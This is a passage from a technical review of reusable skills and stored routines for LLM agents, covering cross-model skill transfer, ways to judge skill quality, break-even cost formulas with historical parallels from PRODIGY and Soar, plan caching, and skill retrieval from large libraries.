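The ranking of extractors may depend on the harness. Huang and colleagues repeated part of the spreadsheet test in Claude Code and Codex, where the agent works interactively with tools. Skills from three of the extractors added only 0.4 points on average, and GPT-5.4, which had ranked below the other two, ranked above them. In Codex, GPT-5.4 gained 4.0 points from its own skill and lost 5.5 with the one from GPT-5.4-mini. In the original harness, it had gained 4.3 and 9.0. The new scores all fall on half points,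 which suggests a single run of 200 tasks, so chance may have produced some of this reversal. Huang and colleagues describe the results as consistent with the main experiment, but the results support the claim that gains vary much more than they support the ranking of extractors.

Changing the harness also raised scores more than most skills did. Without any skill, GPT-5.4 scored 53.5% in Codex, about 16 points more than in the original harness. The best skill in the original harness added less than 15 points.

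### The same skill in different hands

Target evolvability doesn't measure skill use alone, because each target's skills come from its own runs. A target may gain little because it followed the skill badly or because its runs contained little for the extractor to use. Huang and colleagues therefore gave all six targets the same two spreadsheet skills. GPT-5.4-mini wrote one from GPT-5.4's runs and the other from Qwen3.5-9B's. The skill from GPT-5.4's runs raised every target's score, with gains ranging from 1.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 9.5 for Qwen3.5-35B. The skill from Qwen3.5-9B's runs lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points.

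The trajectories suggest why skills affect target models so differently. With a skill in its prompt, GPT-5.4 more often calculated a result in Python and wrote the finished value into the cell instead of writing a formula. It could already do this, but the skill led it to choose the more reliable method more often. Qwen3.5-9B switched from rewriting whole tables to editing the workbook in place. This preserved the workbook's structure better but required more complicated steps, and the small model made more mistakes in them.

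*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) more clearly separates writing a skill from using it. The system revises a skill over several rounds, keeps notes on what failed, and accepts a change only if it raises the score on validation tasks. On questions about long documents, the small model Qwen-3.5-4B produced a skill that lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5%. The same skill raised the larger Qwen-3.6-27B's score from 42.1% to 52.9%. The small model had found a useful search procedure but, when using it, tended to abandon it partway and go back to its usual way of reading.

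A skill written by a weak model can also limit a stronger one. Qwen-3.5-4B wrote a spreadsheet skill that raised its own score from 14.6% to 21.1% but lowered Gemini-3.5-Flash's from 50.5% to 18.1%. The skill's advice to use single-line Python commands helped Qwen avoid errors but kept Gemini from writing a complete script. The skill also included extra diagnostic steps, which could use up Gemini's limited number of actions before it finished.

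Tang and colleagues partly disagree with Huang and colleagues' conclusion that a skill's usefulness doesn't depend on model scale. Within the Qwen family, WikiSkill added 12.3 points for the 4B model, 17.5 for the 9B and 23.9 for the 27B. When all three used the same spreadsheet skill, written by the 27B model, they gained 18.4, 26.2 and 40.9 points. Larger models within a family may therefore be better at following a skill, even if the largest model doesn't write the best ones. The two Qwen targets in Huang and colleagues' study gained 1.2 and 0.9 points on average, a difference too small to settle the question.

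### Does harm appear in other tests?

Several later papers report skills that helped every model that used them. In *SkillSmith* (2026), a skill written with Qwen3.6-27B raised the scores of three models on two benchmarks by 7.8 to 48.2 points. In *VeriSkill* (2026), a skill for program verification raised the score of every model tested by 15.3 to 43.7 points. In *SkillRevise* (2026), a skill produced with GPT-5.5 helped all four other models, though each did better still with a skill revised for that model. That comparison used only tasks on which GPT-5.5 had succeeded, which favours its skills.

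These systems revise a skill based on results before passing it on, whereas Huang and colleagues' extractors wrote theirs without trying them out. That difference may explain much of the contrast. Revision doesn't eliminate the risk, since the WikiSkill skill that hurt Gemini's performance so much had also been validated, but only with the model that wrote it. *OpenSkill* (2026) gave weaker models three skill libraries that Claude Opus 4.6 had written using different methods. The models did worse with one of these libraries, made with a method called AutoSkill, than with no skills.

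The match between the model that writes a skill and the model that uses it may matter in other comparisons too. In *SkillCommit* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B gained 26.28 points from skills written by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 20.78 from skills written by GPT-5.4. The larger Qwen model may write better skills, or a model may make better use of skills written by a model from its own family. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skills built from several models' runs reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 36.0–59.4% for skills built from a single model's runs.

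Even curated skills can help one agent and hinder another. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the SkillsBench tasks with nine combinations of model and harness. On 32 of 87 tasks (36.78%), the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Some of these splits will be due to chance, since each task had nine comparisons, but the trajectories also show agents struggling to carry out procedures the skills recommended.

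In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues measured gains with one skill per domain, always in the target's prompt, with no retrieval. Tang and colleagues did the same with their active skills. This makes it easier to attribute a change in score to the skill's content, but it doesn't test whether agents can find and open the right skill, which they need to do in practice. *Skill-Use* (2026) tests agents that see only a skill's name and short description and have to open the rest themselves. Its score combines opening the right skill, following the procedure and avoiding forbidden operations. Among agents covering eight models in two harnesses, the best scored 0.613 out of 1.

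### What useful skills have in common

Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to extract skills from sets of trajectories, varying the share of successful runs from 100% to 0%. Skills written only from failures did worst in all three domains they tested. Spreadsheet skills improved with more successes and software repair did best with mostly successes, but household tasks did best with mostly failures. In a household game, a failed run shows which actions the game rejects and which make no progress, so an agent that knows them has less to explore.

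Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, found the same weakness in skills made only from failures. They tested two agents on three benchmarks of terminal tasks. In all six combinations, a skill made from five failed runs lowered the agent's score compared with having no skill, while one made from five successful runs raised it. They appear to have tested the skills on the same tasks the runs came from, so the gains may not carry over to new tasks.

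The extractor also needs to know which runs failed. When Jiang and colleagues hid this information, skills built only from successes performed about the same, but skills built from a mix of successes and failures performed much worse. With skills built from three successes and two failures, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 74.6% of attempts at one benchmark when the extractor knew which runs had failed, and 40.0% when it didn't. Benchmarks supply this information, but elsewhere the agent would depend on a judge like the one in ReUseIt, whose mistakes could end up in the skill.

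The layout of a skill seems to matter little. Huang and colleagues had a model rewrite one spreadsheet skill as a numbered list, a bulleted list, a checklist and plain prose, while preserving its content. Differences between formats were not statistically significant for any of the six targets (all p > 0.34) and were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. By contrast, changing the extractor had a significant effect on five of the six targets.

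GPT-5.4 improved more with a skill that described likely mistakes and how to prevent them than with one that gave general advice. The first skill, written by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, added 14.7 points. It warns that a formula written into a file isn't calculated automatically, so the agent should calculate the value in Python and write that instead. It also tells the agent to delete rows from the bottom up, as some of Trace2Skill's patches did, and to find columns by their headers. GPT-5.4's own skill, which added 4.3 points, gives sensible but general advice to establish exactly what the task requires before coding and to keep edits small.

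The extraction prompt may have contributed to this difference. It instructed every extractor to make patterns as broad as possible and to leave out file names, error messages and API calls. An extractor that followed these instructions closely would tend to write the generic advice that helped least. GPT-5.4 might therefore rank low partly because it followed the prompt, and a different prompt could change the order.

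Some of the useful advice also suits the test more than the user. For example, writing calculated values into a spreadsheet instead of formulas helps when a checking program reads the cells without recalculating them, but someone who plans to change the figures later would usually want the formulas. A gain on a benchmark shows that a skill helps the agent meet that benchmark's criteria, which can differ from what a user wants.

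### Can a reader tell which skill is better?

Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the texts of two skills written for the same target and domain, and asked which would produce better performance. They tested 151 pairs whose performance gains differed by more than half a point, randomised the order of the skills in each pair, and took the majority of nine votes. GPT-5.4 picked the better skill in 46.4% of pairs, which is close to chance. When the gains differed by at least 5 points, it was right only 15.8% of the time.

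The second figure, 15.8%, rests on few cases and is consistent with 3 correct answers out of 19. The published gains for household tasks, spreadsheets and software repair include about 20 gaps that large and just over 150 of more than half a point, so the test probably covered only these three domains. Eighteen of the 20 large gaps are in spreadsheets, and many involve the same few skills.

The judge may also have preferred writing like its own. In 15 of those 20 pairs, one skill came from a GPT model and the other from a Gemini or Qwen model. The GPT model's skill was worse in 12 of the 15, so a judge that always chose it would have been right only 3 times. The result is good evidence that this judge couldn't rank these skills, but weaker evidence that better-sounding skills generally perform worse. Repeating the test with a judge from another developer would help separate the two explanations.

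Specific criteria made the same judge much better. GPT-5.4 compared 17 pairs with large gaps and proposed seven criteria. Huang and colleagues kept the three that best matched the measured gains:

- The skill explains the mechanism behind a failure.
- It gives concrete steps that refer to the actual tools and objects.
- It forbids particular high-risk actions.

With this rubric, the judge picked the better skill in 73.8% of pairs, including most of those with large gaps. But the criteria came from high-gap pairs in the same set of results, and the researchers tested the rubric on the same 151 pairs that the judge had failed on before. The improvement therefore partly reflects how well the criteria describe those pairs, and accuracy on new skills could be lower. The three chosen criteria were also only slightly better than two of the rejected ones. The better skill scored higher on each chosen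 criterion in 65–66% of comparisons, compared with 63% for each of those two.

Huang and colleagues also tested the rubric by using it to write skills. They added its three criteria to the extractor's instructions and tested the new skills with three targets in three domains. The new skills did better than the originals in all nine combinations, by an average of 1.55 points. If the rubric made no difference, the chance of nine improvements out of nine would be 1 in 512. This result supports the rubric more strongly than the judge's accuracy does, because the targets had to complete tasks with the new skills.

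The size of the effect is less certain. The three spreadsheet gains ranged from 2.3 to 3.7 points, but none of the other six exceeded 1.25. The tests also reused domains, targets and probably held-out tasks that had shaped the rubric, even though two fresh domains, web search and function calling, were available. Even an improved skill can be worse than no skill. On household tasks, Qwen3.5-35B scored 57.2% with no skill, 53.7% with the original skill and 54.1% with the new one.

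For comparison, GPT-5.4 wrote a rubric from general writing criteria, such as clarity, completeness and conciseness. Skills written with this rubric scored 0.59 points lower on average than the originals. One case, GPT-5.4 on spreadsheets, fell by 6 points, and without that case the average change would be close to zero. The general criteria didn't help, but the evidence that they do harm is weak.

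### Later attempts to score the text

Han, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *SkillEval* that a skill's text can predict its usefulness well. They run the text through a model and measure how much more closely the model's internal activations resemble those for strong examples than those for weak ones, instead of asking the model for an opinion. They score properties such as technical detail and awareness of failures separately. Five of these scores correlated with the measured gain on SkillsBench at about 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

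However, the sample included skills that the researchers had chosen or altered to be weak. Telling a damaged skill from a sound one is easier than ranking two serious attempts, as Huang and colleagues' judge had to do. Han and colleagues also used the scores to guide revisions, which raised the average pass rate from 18.6% to 48.1%. Revisions made without the scores reached 38.3%. Like the rubric experiment, this suggests that specific feedback on a text can improve it. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) also reports a measure that needs only the skills and task descriptions. It multiplies two properties of the skills, neither of which predicted success on its own.

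Ordinary document checks look less reliable. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) scored 145 real skills with about fifty fixed rules and also with a model judge. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.14, and they would have agreed much more if both had tracked usefulness closely.

Kevin and colleagues therefore run an agent on the same task with and without the skill. Over 947 such pairs, covering 58 skills, the agent's overall score rose in 72.8%. This is close to the 75% that Huang and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. The overall NVIDIA score includes whether the agent carried out the skill, and an agent without the skill is bound to do badly on that part. Counting only accuracy and whether the agent reached its goal, the average gain was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. *SkillGen* makes the same kind of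 comparison for candidate skills during the writing process, so it detects tasks that the agent fails because of a skill as well as those it newly completes.

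## When a stored routine saves more than it costs

A routine can raise an agent's success rate and still take more effort than it saves. Writing and testing it takes effort up front, and a later run that uses it may take more effort than doing the task from scratch. Researchers who call a routine "low-cost" therefore have to state their unit of measurement and which parts of the process they counted.

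### Four units and two scopes

| Unit | What it counts | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Actions the agent takes | One shortcut call may perform ten taps |
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Prices per token differ between models, and between input and output |
| Money | The bill at current prices | Prices change |
| Time | Seconds until the task ends | Server load and slow screens affect it |

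These measures can give different results. In MAS-Bench, dynamic shortcuts reduced the number of steps on completed tasks but made the agent 14% slower overall. Peng and colleagues, who built EvoClawBench, tested four of its tasks with an agent that wrote a skill either beforehand or after a first run. Both workflows used about 2.8 million tokens, but writing the skill beforehand cost $0.66 and writing it after a first run cost $0.81, probably because the mix of input and output tokens differed.

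Peng and colleagues also distinguish execution-only cost, which covers just the run that uses the skill, from end-to-end cost, which adds the work of producing the skill, including the first run if the agent learned the skill from it. A routine can have a low execution-only cost but a high end-to-end cost. In the stricter sense, a routine is low-cost if the agent's total cost over all its tasks, including the cost of making the routine, is lower than it would be without the routine.

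### The break-even point

The number of tasks needed to recover the tokens spent on a stored routine depends on seven quantities. This table gives illustrative values, with token counts in thousands.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cost of writing and testing the routine | 300 |
| q | Share of tasks where the routine applies | 0.3 |
| c0 | Cost of such a task without the routine | 100 |
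| c1 | Cost of such a task with it | 60 |
| f | Share of uses in which the routine fails | 0.25 |
| d | Extra cost of recovering from a failure | 40 |
| r | Cost of looking for a routine, paid on every task | 2 |

When the routine applies, it saves c0 − c1 − f·d on average, which is 100 − 60 − 10 = 30. It applies to only 30% of tasks, so the saving per task is 9, and the lookup reduces this to 7. Over n tasks, the total saving is

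n × [q(c0 − c1 − f·d) − r] − A

Setting this to zero gives the break-even point:

n = A / (q(c0 − c1 − f·d) − r)

In the example, 300 / 7 is just under 43, so the routine breaks even at the 43rd task, after about 13 uses. If the denominator is zero or negative, the routine never breaks even.

| Change to the example | Net saving per task | Tasks to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 43 |
| The routine fails half the time | 4 | 75 |
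| The routine applies to 10% of tasks | 1 | 300 |
| The routine applies to 5% of tasks | −0.5 | Never |
| Lookup costs 10 instead of 2 | −1 | Never |
| The system writes five routines to get one worth keeping | 7 | 215 |

Lookup matters so much because the agent has to do it even on the 70% of tasks where the routine doesn't help. For example, a shopping agent that also answers email must check whether add_product applies to each email.

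The formula assumes that these quantities stay constant. If a routine needs 43 tasks to break even and the shop redesigns its app after 30, the routine never breaks even. Sharing a routine helps it break even sooner, since a thousand users can reach 43 tasks in a morning.

### The utility problem

Work on planning programs in the 1980s used the same reasoning. One such program, PRODIGY, searched through possible sequences of actions and learned control rules that picked out promising branches and eliminated dead ends. In *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) set the condition that the total benefit of applying these rules must exceed the total effort of testing whether they apply. PRODIGY had to test its rules at each step, so a growing collection could take more time to check than it saved in search. Researchers came to call this the utility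 problem.

Holder (1990) describes how PRODIGY dealt with this problem. It estimated how much work each rule took to match, how much it saved when applied and how often it applied, and stopped considering any rule whose utility became negative. In the notation above, a rule is worth keeping if q times the saving exceeds r. An agent should count A, the effort of writing a routine, when deciding whether to write a new one, but not when deciding whether to keep an old one, because that effort has already been spent.

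In Minton's experiments, typically only about 20% of the rules PRODIGY generated passed this test and were kept, according to *Book Review* (Zito-Wolf, 1991), an assessment of Minton's 1988 book on the system. With those rules, PRODIGY solved problems two to three times as fast in three domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. Handwritten rules did only slightly better. Zito-Wolf also points out that the system can credit poor rules with some of the savings from good ones, so it may discard the wrong rule.

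Soar saves the result of each subgoal as a new rule, or chunk, and a single rule could cause the slowdown. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, compared eight tasks before and after chunking. They measured chunking's effects on the number of actions and on the speed of each action separately, then multiplied the two to get the overall change in speed.

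| Task | Reduction in actions | Speed per action (before = 1) | Overall speed (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-puzzle | 6.53-fold | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| 2-Queens | 5.21-fold | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Grid | 13.54-fold | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Magic-square | 6.59-fold | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Syllogisms | 11.59-fold | 0.89 | 10.27 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.20-fold | 0.83 | 5.16 |
| Water jug | 9.13-fold | 0.57 | 5.22 |
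| Farmer | 11.09-fold | 0.45 | 5.04 |

After learning chunks, Soar took far fewer actions on every task but became slower on four of them. On Magic-square, after it had learned only five chunks, each action took about 25 times as long and the program took four times as long overall.

The extra time came from matching. Suppose a rule applies when the program is at point x, x connects to some point z, and z connects to some point y. To find every match, the program has to try every y for each z. If every point connects to ten others, there are 100 combinations to check, and a rule with five links has 100,000. In ordinary problem-solving, Soar could use stored knowledge to avoid unpromising paths, but its matcher always looked for every match. A chunk could therefore replace a search that Soar was able to guide with an exhaustive one.

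Tambe and colleagues found expensive chunks in only these four of several dozen tasks. They proposed restricting the language for describing tasks so that the computation needed to match a chunk would grow only in proportion to its size. This meant people had to describe some tasks in a more cumbersome way. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* distinguishes the problem of individual expensive rules from the combined load of many rules that each take little computation to match.

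A skill can also make each of a language model's steps more expensive, even though the model doesn't match rules in this way. Once the agent opens a skill, its text usually stays in the model's input for the rest of the run. Over 20 model calls, a 2,000-token skill adds 40,000 input tokens, although providers often charge less for text that the model has just processed. The skill saves tokens only if it shortens the run by more than 40,000 tokens.

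### Whether EvoClawBench's skills could pay for themselves

Peng and colleagues report the ratio of the baseline's tokens to those used by the whole skill workflow. A ratio below 1 means the workflow used more tokens. The multiples in brackets are the inverse of this ratio.

| Model | Skill written beforehand | Skill written after a first run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.38 (2.6 times the tokens) | 0.30 (3.3 times) |
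| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.21 (4.8 times) | 0.26 (3.8 times) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.32 (3.1 times) | 0.28 (3.6 times) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 (2.8 times) | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.40 (2.5 times) | – |

The right-hand column makes skills learned from experience look somewhat worse than they are, because it counts the whole first run as part of learning the skill. A user who wanted the charger would have needed that run anyway. Compared with two ordinary runs, the three workflows used 1.7 to 1.9 times as many tokens.

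The two gaps in the table match the two workflows whose scores collapsed in OpenClaw, one of the benchmark's two harnesses. This suggests that the ratios come from OpenClaw, where agents failed most tasks in every condition. If those agents stopped early, the baseline would have been unusually low, and the overhead would look larger than it would for agents that finish their tasks.

The end-to-end ratios assume that the agent uses each skill once, so they can't show whether repeated use would recover the cost of writing it. At the best ratio, 0.40, writing the skill and using it once cost 2.5 times the baseline. If each use cost 0.8 of the baseline, writing the skill cost 1.7 times the baseline, and the agent would save 0.2 per use and recover the writing cost after nine uses. With a ratio of 0.21 and the same saving per use, it would need 20 uses. If using the skill cost as much as an ordinary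 run, the agent would never recover the writing cost.

Peng and colleagues measured this directly for GPT-5.4 mini in OpenClaw on 12 tasks that the agent did well without skills. The runs with skills used no fewer tokens and cost no less money than the direct runs, so the execution-only ratio was at most 1 and neither skill workflow could ever break even on tokens or money. In total, the direct runs cost $1.26, the workflow with skills written beforehand cost $3.75, and the one with skills written after a first run cost $4.13. Both skill workflows also scored slightly lower. Only the extra time spent could be recovered, after 14 reuses for skills written beforehand and 9 for skills written after a first run. The figure of 14 implies that using the skills cut the running time by only about a tenth.

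A single run of each condition is weak evidence for a saving that small. In the four-task check, an agent used 0.54 million tokens with an empty skill and 0.80 million when it solved the tasks directly. If token use can fall by a third for reasons unrelated to a skill's content, the "never" for GPT-5.4 mini might change if the runs were repeated. For the other four models, the answer depends on how many tokens a run with a skill uses, which can't be worked out from the end-to-end ratios.

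### Reusing plans

*Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) found large savings with a much cheaper way of making routines. Its agent uses one model to plan and a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to carry out the plan.

1. A cheap model reduces the request to a keyword. For example, a request to average all the numbers in a document becomes "mean calculation".
2. The system looks for exactly the same keyword in its store of plans.
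3. If it finds one, the small model adapts the stored plan to the new request. Otherwise GPT-4o, a larger and more expensive model, makes a new plan.
4. When GPT-4o's plan leads to a correct result, a fixed program cuts the log down to its essentials. A cheap model then removes names and numbers, and the system stores the result as a template.

Average cost fell by 50.31%, while accuracy was 96.61% of that achieved by planning with GPT-4o every time. The saving ranged from about 25% on one set of competition mathematics problems to 76% on GAIA, a set of varied tasks for a general assistant. Zhang and colleagues also report an average 27.28% reduction in running time, but this figure matches their measurement on 100 questions about companies' financial reports from one benchmark, FinanceBench.

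With this method, a template recovers its cost on FinanceBench the first time the agent uses it. The agent reused a plan for 46 of 100 questions. GPT-4o cost about 3.2 cents per question without a stored plan, while the small planner cost about 0.04 cents per question with one. Making a template cost about 0.03 cents. In EvoClawBench, by contrast, writing a skill beforehand takes a separate agent session, and the same model then does the task.

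Most of the saving comes from replacing an expensive planner with a cheap one, which an agent could also do without stored plans. On GAIA, the small planner alone cost $3.16 and answered 19.39% correctly, GPT-4o alone cost $69.02 and answered 37.58%, and the system with templates cost $16.27 and answered 36.97%. Sending a random fifth of the tasks to GPT-4o and the rest to the small planner would have cost about as much as the system with templates, but the expected score would be only about 23%, so the templates evidently do more than shift work to a cheaper model. The size of the saving depends on the price gap between the two models, which both date from 2024.

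Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the store and how closely a keyword had to match, which changed how often the agent reused a plan on FinanceBench.

| Questions that reused a plan | Cost | Accuracy | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $3.97 | 92.0% | 2,233 |
| 13% | $3.51 | 88.0% | 1,912 |
| 28% | $2.95 | 85.0% | 1,773 |
| 46% | $1.86 | 85.5% | 1,425 |
| 54%, with looser matching | $1.15 | 83.0% | 1,220 |
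| 64%, with still looser matching | $0.93 | 77.0% | 1,045 |

Without caching, the questions took 1,959 seconds. With caching and a reuse rate of 2%, the system was 14% slower because it spent more than six minutes writing templates it hardly used. Caching starts to save time at a reuse rate somewhere between 2% and 13%. The financial risk is much smaller, since extracting keywords and writing templates made up only 1.31% of the cost on average even when the agent never reused a plan.

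Looser matching raises q in the formula, but it also raises f, since more of the retrieved plans fit badly. The agent may not notice a bad plan and recover, so the result can be a wrong answer instead of a higher cost. Even with exact matching, accuracy was 6.5 points lower at a 46% reuse rate than at 2%. With about 100 questions, chance could explain much of that difference, but the table gives little reason to think that reuse is harmless.

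A new store also starts empty. In a separate run on FinanceBench, the first fifth of the questions accounted for 32% of the total cost and the last fifth for about 11%, although the fourth fifth cost nearly twice as much as the third. Users who know the workload in advance can fill the store first, but then they pay for the practice runs.

The saving also depends on what the system stores. When Zhang and colleagues stored complete logs of earlier runs instead of short templates, the small planner had trouble with the long text. Accuracy on FinanceBench was 72.0%, compared with 85.5% with templates, and the cost rose slightly, to $1.99.

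### Compiled scripts

Turning a run into a script can save more than reusing a plan, because the script can act without calling a model. The speed-ups that Bai and colleagues measured when phone agents replayed saved actions correspond to a c1 of 53–83% of c0, measured in time. The agent had to do the original run anyway, so A covers only the work of turning the saved actions into a template.

A script that still calls a model may save nothing. FlowScout's workflows cost more per run (c1) than an agent that decides each action as it goes (c0), so reusing them cannot recover the cost of building them.

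For a script that calls no model, the failure rate matters most. Suppose the script costs nothing to run, and the agent has to do the whole task the ordinary way whenever the script fails. The average saving per use is then c0 × (1 − f), where c0 is the cost of doing the task the ordinary way and f is the failure rate. If the script fails nine times in ten, as calls to the whole-task replays in MAS-Bench did, it saves at most 10% of c0. If cleaning up after each failure costs more than about a ninth of c0, using the script costs more than it saves.

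### Paying more for a higher success rate

The break-even formula treats a finished task and a failed one as equally good. To include success, let v be the value of one more successful task, in the same unit as the costs, and let s0 and s1 be the success rates without and with the routine on tasks where it applies. The routine then saves more than it costs to run if

q × (c0 − c1 − f·d + v(s1 − s0)) > r

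In the earlier example, a lookup cost of 10 meant that the agent lost 1,000 tokens per task. If the routine also raised success by 5 percentage points, the agent would gain 0.3 × 0.05 × v = 0.015v per task, where v is the value of a success in tokens. This gain covers the loss if a success is worth at least about 67,000 tokens, which is less than an ordinary task uses. Small improvements in success can therefore outweigh large differences in token use.

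By the same calculation, a routine that saves money may still not be worth using. On FinanceBench, reusing plans for 46% of questions instead of 2% saved $2.11 but lost about 6.5 correct answers, a saving of roughly 32 cents per answer lost. That might be acceptable to someone sorting thousands of old reports, but someone making an investment decision would gladly pay 32 cents for a correct figure.

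*SkillLens*, a 2026 paper on reusing skills at several levels of detail, chooses a library to maximise task quality, scored between 0 and 1, minus a normalised cost. That cost includes finding, checking and rewriting skills as well as the final run. The normalisation determines how much a skill must improve results to justify its use. If an ordinary run counts as 0.1, a skill that doubles the cost has to raise success by more than 10 points. The measure leaves out the work of writing the skill, so a skill can score well without ever saving enough to make up for that work.

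When a user can see that a run failed and start it again, a higher success rate also saves time. The workflows in ReUseIt raised success on web tasks from 24.2% to 70.1%. The practice runs for one flight search took nearly 53 minutes. If each attempt takes 2 minutes 38 seconds and succeeds or fails independently of the others, an agent needs on average about 10.9 minutes to succeed without the workflow and 3.8 minutes with it. The time saved would exceed the practice time after eight searches. This estimate is optimistic, since the workflow's checks take extra time and the success rates are averages over fifteen different tasks. But an agent that has failed once may well fail again in the same way, which would make the workflow more valuable.

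A routine should also be compared with other ways of using the same number of tokens. One of EvoClawBench's skill workflows uses as many tokens as two to four ordinary attempts at the task. If a program can check the result, as tests do for some code, making several attempts and keeping the one that passes may raise success more than a skill does. Further attempts are much less useful when the result can't be checked or a mistake is hard to undo. If a shopping agent orders the wrong charger, trying again buys a second charger without undoing the first order, so a routine that gets the first order right may be worth several times the tokens it uses.

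## What happens as the collection of routines grows

A shopping agent with one stored routine, add_product, only has to decide whether that routine fits the request. After a year it might have 300 routines, including near-copies and some for apps that have since changed. The agent then has to find the right one, and a person or program has to keep the collection in order. Each search also adds computation.

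### How an agent searches its library

If each of the 300 routines took 2,000 tokens, loading them all would put 600,000 tokens into the model's input before the task began. The standard skill format avoids this through progressive disclosure, in which the harness loads only names and short descriptions at first. Even an excellent routine may therefore go unused if its description is vague. *Skill-Use* tests progressive disclosure with 79 real skills and 177 tasks.

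With thousands of routines, even the descriptions take up too much room, so the agent needs a search tool. A keyword search looks for descriptions that share words with the request. A semantic search turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It can connect "we're out of batteries" with add_product even though they share no words.

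Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, compared methods for searching 34,198 skills from public code repositories, plus the curated skills from SkillsBench. They measured what share of a task's curated skills appeared among the top five results. In the methods where an agent wrote the queries, the agent was Claude Opus 4.6.

| Search method | Curated skills in the top five |
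|---|---|
| Semantic search with the task description as the query | 47.0% |
| Agent writes its own queries, keyword search only | 26.6% |
| Agent writes its own queries, semantic search only | 63.1% |
| Agent writes its own queries, both kinds of search, full text included | 65.5% |

Semantic search improved by 16 points when the agent could reword its query and inspect the results. The best method still missed about a third of the curated skills when looking at five results, and looking at ten raised the share it found only to 68.3%.

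Skills with similar wording can also do different jobs. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding scores with a language model's ratings of whether two skills do the same job. Reading a JSON file and reading a JSONL file had an embedding similarity of 0.93 out of 1, but the model rated their equivalence at only 0.30. A JSON file holds one data structure and a JSONL file holds one on each line, so a program for one usually fails on the other. Conversely, "cross-document reconciliation" and "multi-document evidence synthesis" had an embedding similarity of only 0.589, but the model rated their equivalence at 0.95.

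Some systems therefore also rank routines by how well they have worked before. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, give each skill s a utility score u(s) between 0 and 1 and rank the candidates for a task by

score = (1 − w) × relevance + w × u(s)

with w set to 0.6. A skill with relevance 0.9 and utility 0.3 scores 0.54, so it loses to one with relevance 0.7 and utility 0.8, which scores 0.76.

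Like the scores in Skill1, utility is a running average of the results on tasks for which the system retrieved the skill. It doesn't measure how much the skill helped. A useless skill will score well if the system keeps retrieving it for easy tasks, and a valuable one for hard tasks may score badly. The system also gives each task three skills and credits all of them with the same result. Comparing runs with and without each skill would be fairer, but it would need many more runs.

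### Skills from a large public collection

Liu and colleagues then tested how much skills still help when the agent has to find and choose them itself. The table shows Claude Opus 4.6's results on 84 SkillsBench tasks, each run three times.

| What the agent has | Success |
|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load all of them | 55.4% |
| Curated skills, which the agent may load or ignore | 51.2% |
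| Curated skills mixed with similar ones from the collection | 43.5% |
| Five skills from a search that includes the curated ones | 40.1% |
| Five skills from a search that excludes the curated ones | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

Mixing in similar skills lowered the score by 7.7 points, although every curated skill was still available. The agent loaded all the curated skills in 49% of runs without the added skills and in 31% with them. MAS-Bench's distractor test found a comparable problem with irrelevant shortcuts. When the search excluded the curated skills, the agent opened any skill in only 16% of runs, so most of those runs differed little from runs without skills. Under the same condition, two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, scored one or two points lower than they did with no skills, a difference of only a few runs.

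Loading more skills isn't enough either. When Kimi could choose, it opened at least one curated skill in 86% of runs and had a success rate of 38.9%. Instructing it to load all of them left that rate almost unchanged, at 38.5%.

Adapting the skills to the task recovered some of the loss. The agent reads the task and the retrieved skills, makes a trial attempt and judges its own work. It then writes a new set of skills from the useful parts before the scored attempt. On Liu and colleagues' SkillsBench tasks, this raised Claude's success from 40.1% to 48.2% when the search included the curated skills. When the search excluded them, success barely changed, going from 38.4% to 37.9%, which suggests that the procedure needs good skills to start from.

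Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, has no curated skills. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 57.7% of the time without skills, 61.4% with retrieved skills and 65.5% after adapting them. The skills came from a public collection rather than the agent's own experience, so the rise isn't evidence that agents can discover workflows themselves. Part of the last 4.1 points may also come from the agent's earlier trial attempt at the test task. A run with the trial attempt but no retrieved skills would show how much. A public collection may also contain malicious skills, but the benchmark measures only usefulness.

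### Stored but not reused

A system's scores can improve as its library grows, even if it hardly uses what it stored. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined TroVE and LEGO-Prover, two systems that save tools while solving mathematics problems. Both had been reported to improve accuracy, but the paper found that neither directly reused the tools it had learned.

The systems might still have benefited indirectly, for example if an old lemma served as a template for a new one. The researchers ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time, and concluded that indirect reuse alone couldn't explain the improvement. The original tests had relied mostly on accuracy, and their ablations had removed too much at once. If removing the library also reduces the number of attempts the model gets at a problem, the whole drop in accuracy will look like the effect of losing the library.

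Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) re-examined LEGO-Prover in *LLM Library Learning Fails* and remained sceptical. They recommend that future studies observe how a system behaves and give the baseline the same computing budget, which it could use for more attempts.

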